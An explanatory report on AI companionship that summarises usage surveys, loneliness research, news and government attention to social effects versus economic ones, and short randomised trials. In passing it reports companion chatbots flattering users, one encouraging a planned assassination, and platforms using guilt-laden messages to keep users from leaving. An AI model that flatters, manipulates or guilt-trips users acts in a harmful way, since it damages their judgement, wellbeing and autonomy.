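# Social and mental-health effects of AI companionship, and why economic and geopolitical effects get more attention

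## What AI companionship is and how its effects could arise

AI companionship is the use of a conversational computer program for company, comfort or emotional closeness. It dates back to the 1960s, but large language models, which learn to produce text from very large collections of writing, have made the conversation far more fluent and available on nearly every phone. Researchers disagree about whether AI companionship eases loneliness or deepens it, and about how it affects people's dealings with one another. Some also argue, though others dispute it, that governments, the press and the public worry much less about these effects than about how AI will affect jobs, growth and the rivalry between states.

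An AI companion is a chatbot that its maker designs or markets for friendship, romance or emotional support, such as Replika or many of the personas on Character.AI. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) distinguishes these systems from task assistants by their empathetic replies, their lack of a specific task and their makers' aim of creating a lasting bond. It reports over 660 million users for XiaoIce, 28 million active users for Character.AI, 4 million for Chai and 2.5 million for Replika. Companies count users differently, so these figures show scale only roughly.

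A general-purpose assistant, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, is a chatbot built for many tasks, and some people also use it for company. "Companionship use" means using any chatbot for company, whatever its maker intended. The bond seems to differ between companion apps and general-purpose assistants. De Freitas reports that Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone in their lives except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked the assistant below every human relationship. People who install Replika are often already looking for a relationship, so the difference may come as much from the users as from the software.

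Much AI use has no emotional content but may still change social life. Someone who asks ChatGPT to explain a tax form, for example, does not call the brother-in-law who knows about tax. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found that 65% of US adults had used a language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025, and that 69% expected AI to weaken bonds between people, though the second figure measures worry rather than an effect. A better hint comes from Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey of 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17, who were much more likely to choose a chatbot for practical help than for personal matters. Asked whom they would turn to first, 23% chose a chatbot for help with homework, including 38% of 16- and 17-year-olds, but only 5% chose one for feelings or personal problems.

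### From ELIZA to assistants with memory

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program whose best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning the user's statements back into questions. If a user typed that she was unhappy, ELIZA asked about her being unhappy. Users confided in the program even though it didn't understand their words, and the habit of reading understanding into a program's output is still called the "ELIZA effect". Weizenbaum was appalled, and wrote a decade later that short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". He came to detest the idea of computerised psychotherapy, while the astronomer Carl Sagan liked it and imagined a network of therapeutic terminals open to everyone, and both views still have supporters.

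Replika, which appeared in 2017, gave each user a single persona to name and talk to over months or years. Character.AI opened to the public in 2022 and let people create personas and talk to those created by others. General-purpose assistants later gained the features that had set companions apart. OpenAI added spoken conversation to ChatGPT in 2023 and memory of earlier chats in 2024, and its rivals added similar features. An assistant can now bring up a user's divorce aloud, weeks after the user first mentions it. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025), which compares people's relationships with Replika and with ChatGPT, calls such systems "hybrid".

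### How many people use chatbots for company

Estimates of how many people use AI for companionship depend heavily on the survey question. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that about half use chatbots at all. A chart from the same survey, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, shows that 10% of adults use them for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* puts these figures at 20% and 7% for adults under 30, and 2% and 1% for those over 65.

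Three months later, a survey from Elon University put the figure at 27%. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) counts as an "AI companion user" anyone who uses a language model at least occasionally and had used it in the past six months for any of seven purposes, including company when lonely, romantic chat and amusement. According to the report's tables (Rainie and Husser, 2026), 66% of the 1,000 people who qualified had used AI for entertainment, 38% for advice on personal matters, 32% to discuss their feelings, 20% when lonely and 9% for romantic chat. That works out to about 5% of adult internet users who had turned to a chatbot out of loneliness and about 2% for romance. The 5% is close to Pew's 4%, so the two surveys agree fairly well on similar questions, even though their overall figures differ almost sevenfold. Elon University's *Imagining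 the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026) nonetheless describes the whole 27% as having "significant emotional or social interactions" with AI.

Answers within that one survey also depended on the wording. When asked directly whether they considered their AI a friend, 31% of the group said yes. Only 17% chose "somewhat like a friend or confidante" when the other options were "just a tool" and "mostly a tool" with some friendly conversation. Very little of this use was on companion apps. In the past six months, 83% of the group had used ChatGPT and 8% had used Character.AI.

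The best-known figure for teenagers is higher still. *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), from Common Sense Media, a research and advocacy group that wants to keep minors off these products, reported that 72% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had tried one. The full report, *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), is based on a representative survey of 1,060 teenagers in April and May 2025. Before the questions, the teenagers read a definition of companions as "digital friends or characters", with Character.AI and Replika as examples. Under this definition, ChatGPT or Claude could also count if someone used them as companions. The 72% figure can be checked against two other national surveys. One is Pew's survey of 1,458 teenagers in autumn 2025, reported in *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026). The other is a survey by the Rithm Project,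 cited in Hopelab's *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026).

| What the survey counted among US teenagers | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Ever used an AI companion, including ChatGPT in that role | 72% | Robb and Mann |
| Used one at least a few times a month | 52% | Robb and Mann |
| Used one for social interaction or a relationship of any kind | 33% | Robb and Mann |
| Used AI for personal and relational support | 18% | Hopelab |
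| Ever had a casual conversation with a chatbot | 16% | McClain and colleagues |
| Ever got emotional support or advice from a chatbot | 12% | McClain and colleagues |
| Used a companion for emotional or mental health support | 12% | Robb and Mann |
| Used or saw a companion as a friend or best friend | 9% | Robb and Mann |

The 72% figure is hard to square with Pew's survey several months later, in which only 64% of teenagers reported using any chatbot for any purpose. Robb told Klein (2025), in *One-Third of Teens Are as 'Satisfied' Talking to a Chatbot*, that some teenagers may have confused companions with language models such as ChatGPT, though he thought the true number was still large. News coverage exaggerated the figure further. Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) reported that 72% of teenagers "use AI for companionship", a description that fits the 33% better.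 The two surveys asked nearly the same question about emotional support, and both got 12%.

The estimate of one teenager in eight may now be too low. In the census that Common Sense Media ran in March 2026, 37% of the children who use AI had discussed feelings or personal problems with it. That includes 14% who did so less than once a month, while only 13% did so at least weekly. These figures are all counts of people, so someone who seeks comfort from AI once a month and help with spreadsheets every day is counted in full, even though comfort would make up a very small share of their messages.

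### Loneliness, dependence and wellbeing

Loneliness is the distress of having less or poorer social connection than one wants. It differs from being alone, because people can be content in solitude or lonely in a marriage. It can pass in an evening or last for years, and a chatbot might relieve a lonely evening without reducing long-term loneliness.

Emotional dependence means needing a chatbot for comfort so much that a person is distressed when it is unavailable. Researchers measure it with questionnaires. It is easy to confuse with milder reactions to losing access. When the Imagining the Digital Future Center asked its companion users how they would feel if they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, 24% said they would miss it a lot and 36% not at all, but people can miss something a lot without depending on it. Among the children in the Common Sense Media census who use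 AI, 20% said a month without it would be hard, though some of them were surely thinking of homework rather than comfort. Problematic use is the broader term for use that a person struggles to control or that interferes with the rest of life. It is not a recognised diagnosis for chatbots.

Wellbeing is how well a person's life is going by their own report. It includes mood, satisfaction with life and a sense of purpose, and one of these can change without the others. For example, an hour of pleasant chat with an AI companion each night could improve someone's mood for months without making them more satisfied with their life.

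### Why a chatbot might help

The simplest proposed explanation for the effects of AI companionship is that people feel heard. A chatbot answers at once, refers to what the user has just said and does not change the subject to itself. De Freitas treats the result as a form of attachment, the bond that psychologists first described between infants and their carers. In this account, users keep the companion close, turn to it in distress, draw confidence from it and suffer when they lose it. The attachment is strong because the companion is always available, validating and apparently free of judgment, as no human friend can always be. If feeling heard explains the effects, users should feel relief soon after a conversation, and a responsive chatbot should bring more relief than a curt one. The proposal does not imply that the relief will last or build up.

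A chatbot may also serve as practice for dealing with people. In Robb and Mann's survey, 18% of teenagers used companions to practise conversation or social skills, and 39% of companion users said they had applied some skill in real life, most often how to start a conversation. Unlike comfort, which would come sooner, practice should lead to more contact with other people after weeks of use, especially among shy users. The 39% is self-reported, and some of those teenagers may have improved without a companion.

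Without a chatbot, some users would have no one to talk to. One respondent to the Elon survey, isolated by poor health, relied on AI for social contact, while others valued being able to talk without being judged. Rainie and Husser found that 29% of the least sociable companion users had turned to AI when lonely, compared with 15% of the most sociable. The benefit of having a chatbot to talk to should be concentrated among people who lack other help, so a study of well-connected students could miss it entirely.

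### Why a chatbot might harm

Social displacement means that people spend time with an AI, or make requests of it, when they would otherwise have turned to other people. If it occurs, contact with people should fall as AI use rises. Whether this does harm depends on what the lost contact was worth, and an evening with a chatbot may replace television rather than time with friends. The evidence from teenagers is mixed. A third of the companion users in Robb and Mann's survey had taken an important matter to a companion instead of a person, but 80% spent more time with friends than with companions and only 6% spent less. These answers don't show whether time with friends had fallen.

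AI can displace human contact through everyday tasks even when users feel no attachment to it. A student who never thinks of ChatGPT as a friend may stop asking classmates for help and lose the chat that came with it. Each person would lose only a little, but the losses would be spread across most of the population, including people who are no longer asked for help. Surveys of companion users cannot detect these losses.

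Another worry is that a chatbot replies to its user but needs no support or help in return. One Elon respondent said, "Giving to others is a very important element in real relationships." If that is right, companionship use should give comfort without the sense of mattering to someone, and heavy users may grow less patient with people, who do make demands. De Freitas argues almost the reverse, that some companions seem to need care and so satisfy the user's wish to provide it. If so, users who feel guilty about leaving the chatbot and responsible for it should withdraw more from people than other users who get the same amount of comfort from it. The two accounts differ on what the user is missing, and researchers could test them against each other.

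AI companions could also do harm through sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. In a survey of companion users by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, 35% said their chatbot at times agreed with them too much, and 15% said it at times made them feel less in touch with reality. The harm should depend on what the user brings to the conversation, since agreement is far more damaging to someone who has begun to suspect the neighbours of spying than to someone deciding on a holiday. Severe cases should therefore be rare and barely change an average across users.

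Companion apps usually earn money by keeping people in conversation, so their makers have reason to design for it. De Freitas describes an audit of five major companion platforms, all of which used emotional manipulation when users tried to leave. One chatbot's message was "I exist solely for you, remember?" Such messages significantly lengthened engagement in a test on a sample of the general population. If design is the cause, harm should vary between products whose conversation is equally good, and should shrink when a company removes the feature responsible, a quick remedy that the other routes to harm lack.

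Several of these processes could occur at once in the same person. Talking to an AI companion every evening may relieve a user's loneliness each night but, over a year, take the place of an evening class where the user would have met someone. A good result after a week could therefore be consistent with a bad one after a year.

### Four terms needed to read the evidence

In a randomised trial, researchers assign people to conditions by chance, such as a daily chatbot conversation or a daily diary. With enough participants, the groups start out alike on average in both measured and unmeasured traits, so a later difference between them can be attributed to the condition. The result also depends on what the chatbot is compared with, since a chatbot that helps more than doing nothing may still help less than a phone call.

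Reverse causation occurs when the supposed effect produces the supposed cause. In the Common Sense Media census, 54% of children who use AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who use it less than once a month or never. AI may have made the daily users lonelier, or lonely children may use AI more often. A single survey cannot determine which, as the report acknowledges.

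Confounding occurs when a third factor influences both AI use and loneliness. Age could be one such factor, since 17% of the 9- to 12-year-olds used AI daily, compared with 30% of the 16- and 17-year-olds. If older teenagers are also lonelier for reasons unrelated to AI, AI use and loneliness would be correlated even if AI had no effect. Analysts can adjust only for factors they thought to measure.

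A standardised effect expresses a result in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely people's scores spread, so that studies that use different scales can be compared. For two groups, it is the difference between their averages divided by the standard deviation. Daily AI users in the census rated their happiness at 7.9 out of 10 on average, and children who never use AI rated theirs at 8.5. If the standard deviation were 2 points, this gap of 0.6 would be a standardised effect of 0.3. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Because the effect is an average, 0.1 may mean that everyone shifted slightly, or that one person in twenty shifted by two standard deviations and the rest not at all.

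### Economic and geopolitical effects

People compare these social and mental-health effects with AI's economic and geopolitical effects. Economic effects are those on jobs, growth and inequality. Geopolitical effects concern rivalry between states, national security and control over the advanced chips that AI runs on. The categories overlap, since a worker who loses a job may also lose most of her daily company, and a companion app is also a business. Most studies can be classified by what they measure. A study of employment or income is about economic effects, and a study of relationships, loneliness, dependence or wellbeing is about social ones, even if both examine the same layoffs. Anyone counting newspaper articles or laws needs a similar rule, because an article about layoffs that ends by discussing anxiety could otherwise fit either category.

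## How much attention news, governments and the public give to social effects

Counts of news articles, government documents and survey answers partly support the claim that AI's economic and geopolitical effects get more attention than its social effects. News outlets reported AI's economic harms more often than its effects on minds and relationships, and US federal documents mention national security very frequently. But those documents mention unhealthy reliance on AI more often than harm to workers, and half of Americans expect AI to make it harder to form relationships.

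### News coverage from 2022 to 2024

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, counted the negative effects of AI reported in English-language online news between January 2022 and October 2024. They started with 1.2 million articles containing any of 41 keywords, such as "chatbot" or "facial recognition". They kept those from national news outlets with a political-bias rating, and were able to download 42,853. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out the articles that described an effect of AI and to summarise each negative effect in a sentence, which produced 47,731 harms from 16,312 articles in 27 countries. They also had GPT-4o sort the harms into categories, and calculated the share of articles that contained at least one harm in each category.

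Economic risks, meaning those to jobs, financial systems and trading, appeared in about 25% of the articles. A group labelled "cognitive risks" appeared in 14%. An article could count towards both figures. By this measure social effects were a secondary topic. The cognitive group still got about as much coverage as privacy (14%) or discrimination (13%), and twice as much as the possibility that AI destroys humanity (7%). Its share ranged only from 12% in the Middle East to 16% in Oceania, so the low figure is not due to one country's press.

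The cognitive group, however, combines harm to mental and emotional health with over-reliance on AI's judgement and "humanness" risks, meaning the loss of creativity, emotional depth and authentic contact. Two of the authors classified 1,060 of the harms by hand. They put 140 under economic risks, 27 under humanness, 20 under mental and emotional risks and 10 under over-reliance. Economic harms therefore outnumbered mental and emotional ones by seven to one, a much wider gap than 25% against 14%. Not all 20 mental and emotional harms involved companionship, since the category also includes AI-generated images that distort people's idea of a normal body.

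The sorting was also imprecise. GPT-4o found 77% of the harms that the authors classed as cognitive, but the authors placed about a third of the harms it put in that group elsewhere. Some stories about companions ended up under other headings. The authors' example of violent content is Sarai, a Replika companion that encouraged a man who planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II. A story about a lonely man's attachment to a chatbot could therefore count as one about violence.

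This study provides little evidence about geopolitics. It has no category for rivalry between states, and it excludes articles that report no harm, such as favourable articles about a country's lead in chips. The nearest category covers the concentration of AI among a few companies or governments. It accounted for 22 of the 1,060 hand-coded harms, almost the same number as mental and emotional risks, but the full count omits it because GPT-4o recognised so few of these cases.

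Allaham and colleagues began with an existing classification of AI risks, which other researchers had compiled from eight government policies and 16 company policies. It had no category for mental and emotional harm at any level, which may be a sign of how little official attention such harm gets. Allaham and colleagues added one because these harms kept turning up in the news. They call the thin coverage of cognitive risks surprising, given how severe the harm to individuals can be. The case for coverage also depends on how many people are affected.

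The same three researchers, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, ran a second count with different categories in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025). They classified harms from 12,385 articles in six countries, using the seven broad domains of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that merges 56 earlier lists of AI risks. The domain closest to companionship, "human-computer interaction", covers over-reliance, unsafe use and loss of human agency. It received the least coverage, appearing in 9.3% of articles. Socioeconomic and environmental risks appeared in 37% of US articles, and the share in the other countries ranged from 25% (Israel) to 45% (South Africa). These figures overstate economic coverage because the domain also includes pollution, weak regulation and races between developers. Both counts use the same news database, the same period and mostly the same method,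 so the second tests whether the result depends on the categories but offers little independent confirmation.

The second count also found that US outlets covered different aspects of human-computer interaction depending on their political leaning. Left-leaning outlets concentrated on over-reliance, such as doctors accepting an AI system's output without enough scrutiny. Right-leaning outlets wrote more about damage to human relationships and about AI deepening an "epidemic of loneliness". The 9.3% figure does not separate these subjects.

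Both counts are out of date. They stop in October 2024, the month a mother in Florida sued Character.AI over her son's death, and most reporting on such cases came later. They also cover only free English-language articles.

### News coverage in 2025 and 2026

A much larger count, which runs to July 2025, covers 293,729 articles from mainstream outlets around the world (Reitis-Munstermann, Kotseva and colleagues, 2025). It appears in *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a joint publication of the European Commission's research service and the European Parliament. It includes favourable and neutral articles, unlike the counts of harms. An algorithm labelled articles with any of 14 "frames", the angles from which a writer presents a subject. Economic and policy frames were prevalent. The quality-of-life frame, which includes individual wellbeing and happiness, featured more in EU media than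 in media elsewhere. The months with the most articles had many product launches, investments and plans for regulation.

The search terms probably skewed this result towards business coverage. An article qualified only if its title or roughly its first 300 characters contained a phrase such as "generative AI" or "large language model". The terms did not include "chatbot" or "ChatGPT". Reporters who cover corporate investment often use the phrase "generative AI", while a reporter writing about a teenager in love with a Character.AI persona would more likely call it a chatbot. The count is therefore good evidence that the press treats generative AI as an economic and regulatory subject, but it does not reliably measure how often the press writes about companionship.

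*Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026) evaluated 6,006 articles from the first half of 2026, published by 500 leading outlets in 45 markets. CARMA, a firm that analyses media coverage for communications departments, produced the study. Productivity and business transformation were still the dominant themes, and an "AI arms race" between the United States and China was among the four leading narratives. Coverage of military AI surged after conflict broke out between the United States and Iran, so these results may overstate the usual interest in security.

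CARMA also broke down the objections to AI that appeared in the coverage. The largest category was the broad "ethical concerns", at 32%. Job losses were the largest specific objection, at 13%, while monopoly power made up 9%, and military use and privacy 8% each. None of the 11 categories is specifically for loneliness, dependence or mental health. "Ethical concerns" could include all three, so the breakdown doesn't show how objections to AI companionship compare with those about job losses.

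The study's results also depend heavily on how CARMA chose the articles. It covered 6,000 articles from 500 outlets over six months, or about two per outlet per month, far fewer than a leading outlet publishes about AI. Its figures are not always consistent. In the summary, chief executives make up almost half of the commentators in the coverage, but in the chart they make up 30% and other senior executives another 25%. Sanchis gives a reasonable picture of the main themes, but differences of a few percentage points between categories mean little.

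Neither of these newer counts measures companionship separately, so they cannot show whether the lawsuits and deaths of 2025 and 2026 narrowed the gap that Allaham and colleagues found.

### Why incident counts favour severe cases

Another way to follow the news is to count incidents. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects reports of AI causing harm or nearly doing so. Its data come from a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups articles about the same story into an "event", according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts these reports into 14 themes, including child safety, health, privacy and cyberattacks. It finds that coverage is increasing for some themes and intermittent or declining for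 others.

These trends are in each theme's share of the coverage, which can fall even when the number of reports on that theme rises. For example, if reports about child safety doubled while reports about fake videos tripled, child safety could lose share.

The monitor has a deeper limitation for social effects, because it depends on events. Journalists can report a suicide or a lawsuit, but the gradual loss of everyday contact as people take small requests to AI never produces an event to report. Incident counts can therefore include rare severe cases but miss this loss of contact, even if it does more harm in total. They also miss many severe cases. Atherton of the AI Incident Database, a similar collection, told TIME that journalists cover only some incidents and that not all of those reach the database.

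### Government documents

The most detailed evidence on governments' attention comes from the United States. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 federal documents about AI, including laws, bills, executive orders and agency papers, whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. For each of 24 risks and 14 sectors of the economy, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored whether a document left the subject out, mentioned it briefly or covered it well. To cover a risk well, a document had to set out clear measures against it, typically in a paragraph or more.

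The authors used these scores to calculate breadth and depth. Breadth is the share of all 684 documents that mention a subject. Depth is the share of the documents mentioning it that also cover it well. Over-reliance, for example, appears in 82 documents (a breadth of 12%), and 24 of those cover it well (a depth of 29%).

| Subject | Documents that mention it | Documents that cover it well | Depth |
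|---|---|---|---|
| National security (a sector) | 415 | 282 | 68% |
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 73 | 22% |
| Competitive dynamics | 251 | 41 | 16% |
| Over-reliance and unsafe use | 82 | 24 | 29% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 64 | 16 | 25% |
| Inequality and declining job quality | 36 | 7 | 19% |
| Devaluation of human effort | 16 | 0 | 0% |

National security appears in 415 of the documents (61%), and public administration is the only other sector covered in comparable depth. The national security count can't be compared directly with the counts for risks, because a document is included if it refers to the sector at all, perhaps because it funds a navy research project, whereas it counts towards over-reliance only if it describes what could go wrong. A fairer comparison is with "competitive dynamics", the risk that companies or states racing for advantage will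 release unsafe systems. Three times as many documents mention this risk as mention over-reliance, but many do so only in passing. Competitive dynamics is covered well in 41 documents, and over-reliance in 24.

Harm to workers gets even less attention. Only 36 documents mention inequality and declining job quality, the category that includes jobs lost to automation. That is fewer than half as many as mention over-reliance, and only seven cover the category well. So the claim that economic effects get more attention is wrong for federal documents, at least for harms. It might be true for economic benefits, which this count omits. For example, a bill might fund AI research to speed up economic growth without mentioning any risk to workers.

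Over-reliance is also a wider category than emotional dependence. It includes treating an AI as human, becoming emotionally dependent on it, forming inappropriate relationships with it and losing social ties, but also cases such as an official trusting a faulty system in an emergency. Some documents about companions may instead fall under "exposure to toxic content", which covers harmful advice from a chatbot. Only 38 documents mention toxic content, but its depth of 45% is the highest of any risk.

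A mention is a weak sign of priority. In Hung and colleagues' analysis, a narrow bill that never passed counted as much as a major executive order. Their source, the AGORA archive, lists some laws section by section, so a long defence act with many clauses on AI could count several times. The archive also leaves out most general laws that apply to AI without naming it. The count would therefore miss ordinary consumer law that a regulator could use against a companion app that deceives its users, and health law that could restrict a chatbot posing as a therapist. It also excludes state laws, including those on companion chatbots.

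A count of documents cannot show that a subject gets too little attention without a standard for how much it deserves. For that standard, Hung and colleagues used a survey in which 272 experts rated how vulnerable each sector was to each risk. Finance and health care, which includes social assistance, had the largest gaps between rated vulnerability and coverage. They treat these gaps as a rough ranking, because a vulnerability rating and a share of documents are different kinds of quantity. The standard is of limited use for companionship because the experts rated sectors of the economy, and someone who talks to Replika at home does not belong to any of those sectors as a user.

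State governments emphasise different AI risks from the federal government. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) matched the risks in reports from 18 state AI study committees to the same MIT catalogue. Inequality and declining job quality appeared in eight reports (44%) and over-reliance in five (27%), the reverse of the federal order. Races between developers or countries, so prominent in Washington, appeared in only one (5%). With so few reports, the order could easily have come out differently. Some committees were also instructed to focus on jobs. Wisconsin's, for instance, was a task force on "workforce and artificial intelligence".

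The committees' reasons for studying AI were more clearly economic than the risks they listed. Eleven of the 18 reports cited economic growth and ten cited better government operations, though the most common reason, in 15 reports, was responsible governance. Across sectors, the committees also discussed benefits in more depth than risks. When they discussed over-reliance, they often meant relying on AI for decisions or in education, so even the 27% is weak evidence that they considered friendship with chatbots.

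Migineishvili and colleagues compared the committees' reports with the research behind the MIT catalogue, which consists of 65 documents that classify AI risks. Of these documents, 41% mention inequality and job quality and 32% mention over-reliance. Researchers and state officials gave these two subjects similar weight, but loss of human agency appears in 33% of the research documents and only one state report. That category covers people handing decisions to AI and gradually losing the ability to shape their own lives, which might result from years of taking a chatbot's advice.

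International assessments for governments do cover AI companionship. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired, divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes security threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Systemic risks are split into two topics, effects on the labour market and risks to human autonomy. AI companions share the second topic with weakened critical thinking and excessive trust in automated advice. The report notes that companion apps have tens of millions of users, and that a small share of them show signs of greater loneliness and less social contact.

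### What the public expects

Public opinion offers the weakest support for the claim that social effects are neglected. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 50% of Americans expected AI to worsen people's ability to form meaningful relationships, and 5% expected it to improve that ability. Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reported that 71% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, while 5% expected it to lead to more.

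More people expect AI to harm jobs than expect it to harm relationships, but it is unclear how many more. Pew asked the two questions a year apart, and it asked about the number of jobs in the country but about people's ability to form relationships. The wording of the questions may affect the answers as much as the subject does. Rainie and Anderson's figure for weaker bonds between people, 69%, is close to Pew's figure for jobs and well above its figure for relationships.

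Worry about AI in general is rising too. In Pew Research Center's survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Among adults under 30, this share passed half for the first time, reaching 55%. The share of that age group who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs also rose, from 61% to 73% in two years. Young adults turn to chatbots for emotional support more often than other age groups, but they are aware of the social risks. In earlier Pew surveys, they largely expected AI to make it harder to connect with other people.

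None of these questions asked people to choose between concerns. Someone may expect AI to weaken friendships but care far more about keeping a job, or may believe that government can do something about employment but not friendship. CARMA's study, which includes a survey of 6,300 people in 19 countries, comes somewhat closer to a ranking. Sanchis names cybercrime, misinformation and job displacement as major reasons for distrust of AI among the public and in the media, and harm to relationships is not among the three.

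## Experiments that give people a chatbot to talk to

In polls, many people say they expect AI to weaken relationships. Researchers have tested part of this prediction by giving some people a chatbot to talk to and comparing them with people who did something else. A friendly chatbot usually made people feel less lonely straight after a conversation. The trials that lasted two to four weeks have not shown that a chatbot makes people more or less lonely in general, on average.

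### Fifteen minutes with an AI companion

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, make the strongest experimental case that these products help. In April 2023 they assigned online workers, mostly at random, to spend 15 minutes in one of five ways. Some chatted with an AI companion, some with an AI companion that posed as a human, and some with another participant. The rest watched YouTube or did nothing. Before and afterwards, everyone answered three questions about how lonely they felt at that moment, such as whether they felt left out. Scores range from 0 to 100, and higher scores mean more loneliness.

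| Activity for 15 minutes | People analysed | Before | After | Standardised change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −0.25 |
| AI companion posing as a human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −0.30 |
| Another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −0.24 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −0.11 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +0.15 |

Loneliness fell by about 7 points whether people talked to the companion or to a person. It fell by about 3 points among people who watched YouTube, but that drop was not statistically significant.

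These groups were small, so the companion's true effect could be noticeably larger or smaller than a human partner's. The comparison with YouTube is also weaker than it looks, because the researchers tested each group's change separately. A significant fall in one group and a non-significant fall in another do not establish that the two groups differ. The researchers excluded about half of the 601 recruits from the main analysis for failing a comprehension question, but the results held when they were included.

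The comparison with humans also has problems. If the software could not find someone a partner within a minute, it moved that person to the disguised chatbot, so assignment to a human was not fully random. Those who did get a partner talked to another online worker whom they were unlikely ever to meet. The experiment therefore suggests that a companion can match 15 minutes of talking with an anonymous stranger, which is a much lower standard than an evening with a friend.

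### Why feeling heard may matter

In May 2024 De Freitas and colleagues tested which features of a chatbot bring relief. They assigned 1,381 people to talk for 15 minutes to one of three chatbots, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4. One was a caring companion called Jessie. Another was a general assistant instructed to stay formal and offer no emotional replies. The third could help only with grammar, arithmetic and converting units.

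Loneliness fell by 8.7 points among people who talked to Jessie and by 2.1 points among those who used the formal assistant, but hardly changed among users of the limited chatbot. The gap between Jessie and the assistant was 0.38 standard deviations. The same model produced all the replies, so the gap must come from the chatbots' instructions and presentation. But the formal assistant was probably colder than ChatGPT is in ordinary use, so the gap between a companion app and a popular assistant may be smaller.

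Participants also rated how much the chatbot made them feel heard, for instance whether it "put itself in my shoes". Jessie scored 71 out of 100, the assistant 25 and the limited chatbot 12. The researchers ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the difference between groups is due to an intermediate factor. Feeling heard accounted for more than twice as much of Jessie's advantage over the assistant as perceived competence did, which included how well the chatbot kept track of the conversation.

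This result supports the idea that people feel less lonely because they feel heard, but does not prove it. The researchers assigned the chatbot but did not directly control whether people felt heard. After the conversation, people rated both their loneliness and how well the chatbot had understood them, so someone whose mood had already improved may have rated it as more understanding.

Asking people about loneliness before the chat could also have prompted them to notice or report an improvement. De Freitas and colleagues checked this with 713 people who answered the loneliness questions only after their chat. Users of the companion scored 25.6 on loneliness and users of the limited chatbot 36.9, a difference of 0.40 standard deviations. Frustration with a chatbot that declined to talk probably explains little of that difference, because the same limited chatbot had barely changed people's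 loneliness in the earlier experiment.

### A week of daily conversations

Relief after one conversation could come from novelty. De Freitas and colleagues tested whether it lasts by having people talk to a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes a day for a week in April 2024. The companion kept a summary of what it had learned about each user, so it could refer to earlier conversations. A control group only answered the loneliness questions once a day. The main analysis covered the 314 people in the chatbot group and 362 in the control group who completed all seven days.

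Loneliness fell after the chats every day, from an average of 36.6 before a chat to 30.7 after it, a standardised fall of 0.20. The drop was largest on the first day and smaller but steady after that. Scores after the chats were lower than the control group's on all seven days, and the difference was statistically significant on four of them. More people dropped out of the chatbot group (23%) than the control group (14%), but the results were similar when the dropouts were included.

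Loneliness also declined over the week among people who never talked to the chatbot. They spent about a minute and a half a day on a questionnaire, and the researchers suggest that this daily check-in may itself have felt caring. Measuring only the chatbot group would therefore have overstated the chatbot's effect.

The relief does not seem to have built up from day to day, since the gap between the groups did not widen over the week. The control group's loneliness score was about five points higher than the chatbot group's score after its chats, and close to the chatbot group's score before them. If the relief had carried over, people in the chatbot group should have arrived at later sessions less lonely than the control group, but the averages don't show that. A companion that someone uses every evening could still be worth having for the temporary relief.

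### Two weeks with a chatbot or a fellow student

Ruo-Ning Li, a psychology doctoral student at the University of British Columbia (UBC), and her colleagues looked for a lasting change. They recruited 296 students in their first semester, when many people have left old friends and not yet made new ones. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), they randomly assigned each student to one of three daily activities for two weeks. One group texted another first-year student they did not know. A second chatted with Sam, a chatbot designed to listen, validate feelings and check in like a caring friend. The third wrote a one-sentence journal entry.

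The students completed the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a standard questionnaire, before the trial and again on day 15. Loneliness fell by around 9% among those who texted a fellow student and by around 2% in each of the other groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Only the first reduction was significant. These figures are percentages of a score, not standardised effects, so they cannot be compared directly with those from De Freitas and colleagues.

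Sam did improve students' mood in the short term, as they reported less negative mood after chatting with it than after writing in the journal. UBC points out that the trial therefore gives no evidence that the chatbot made anyone lonelier.

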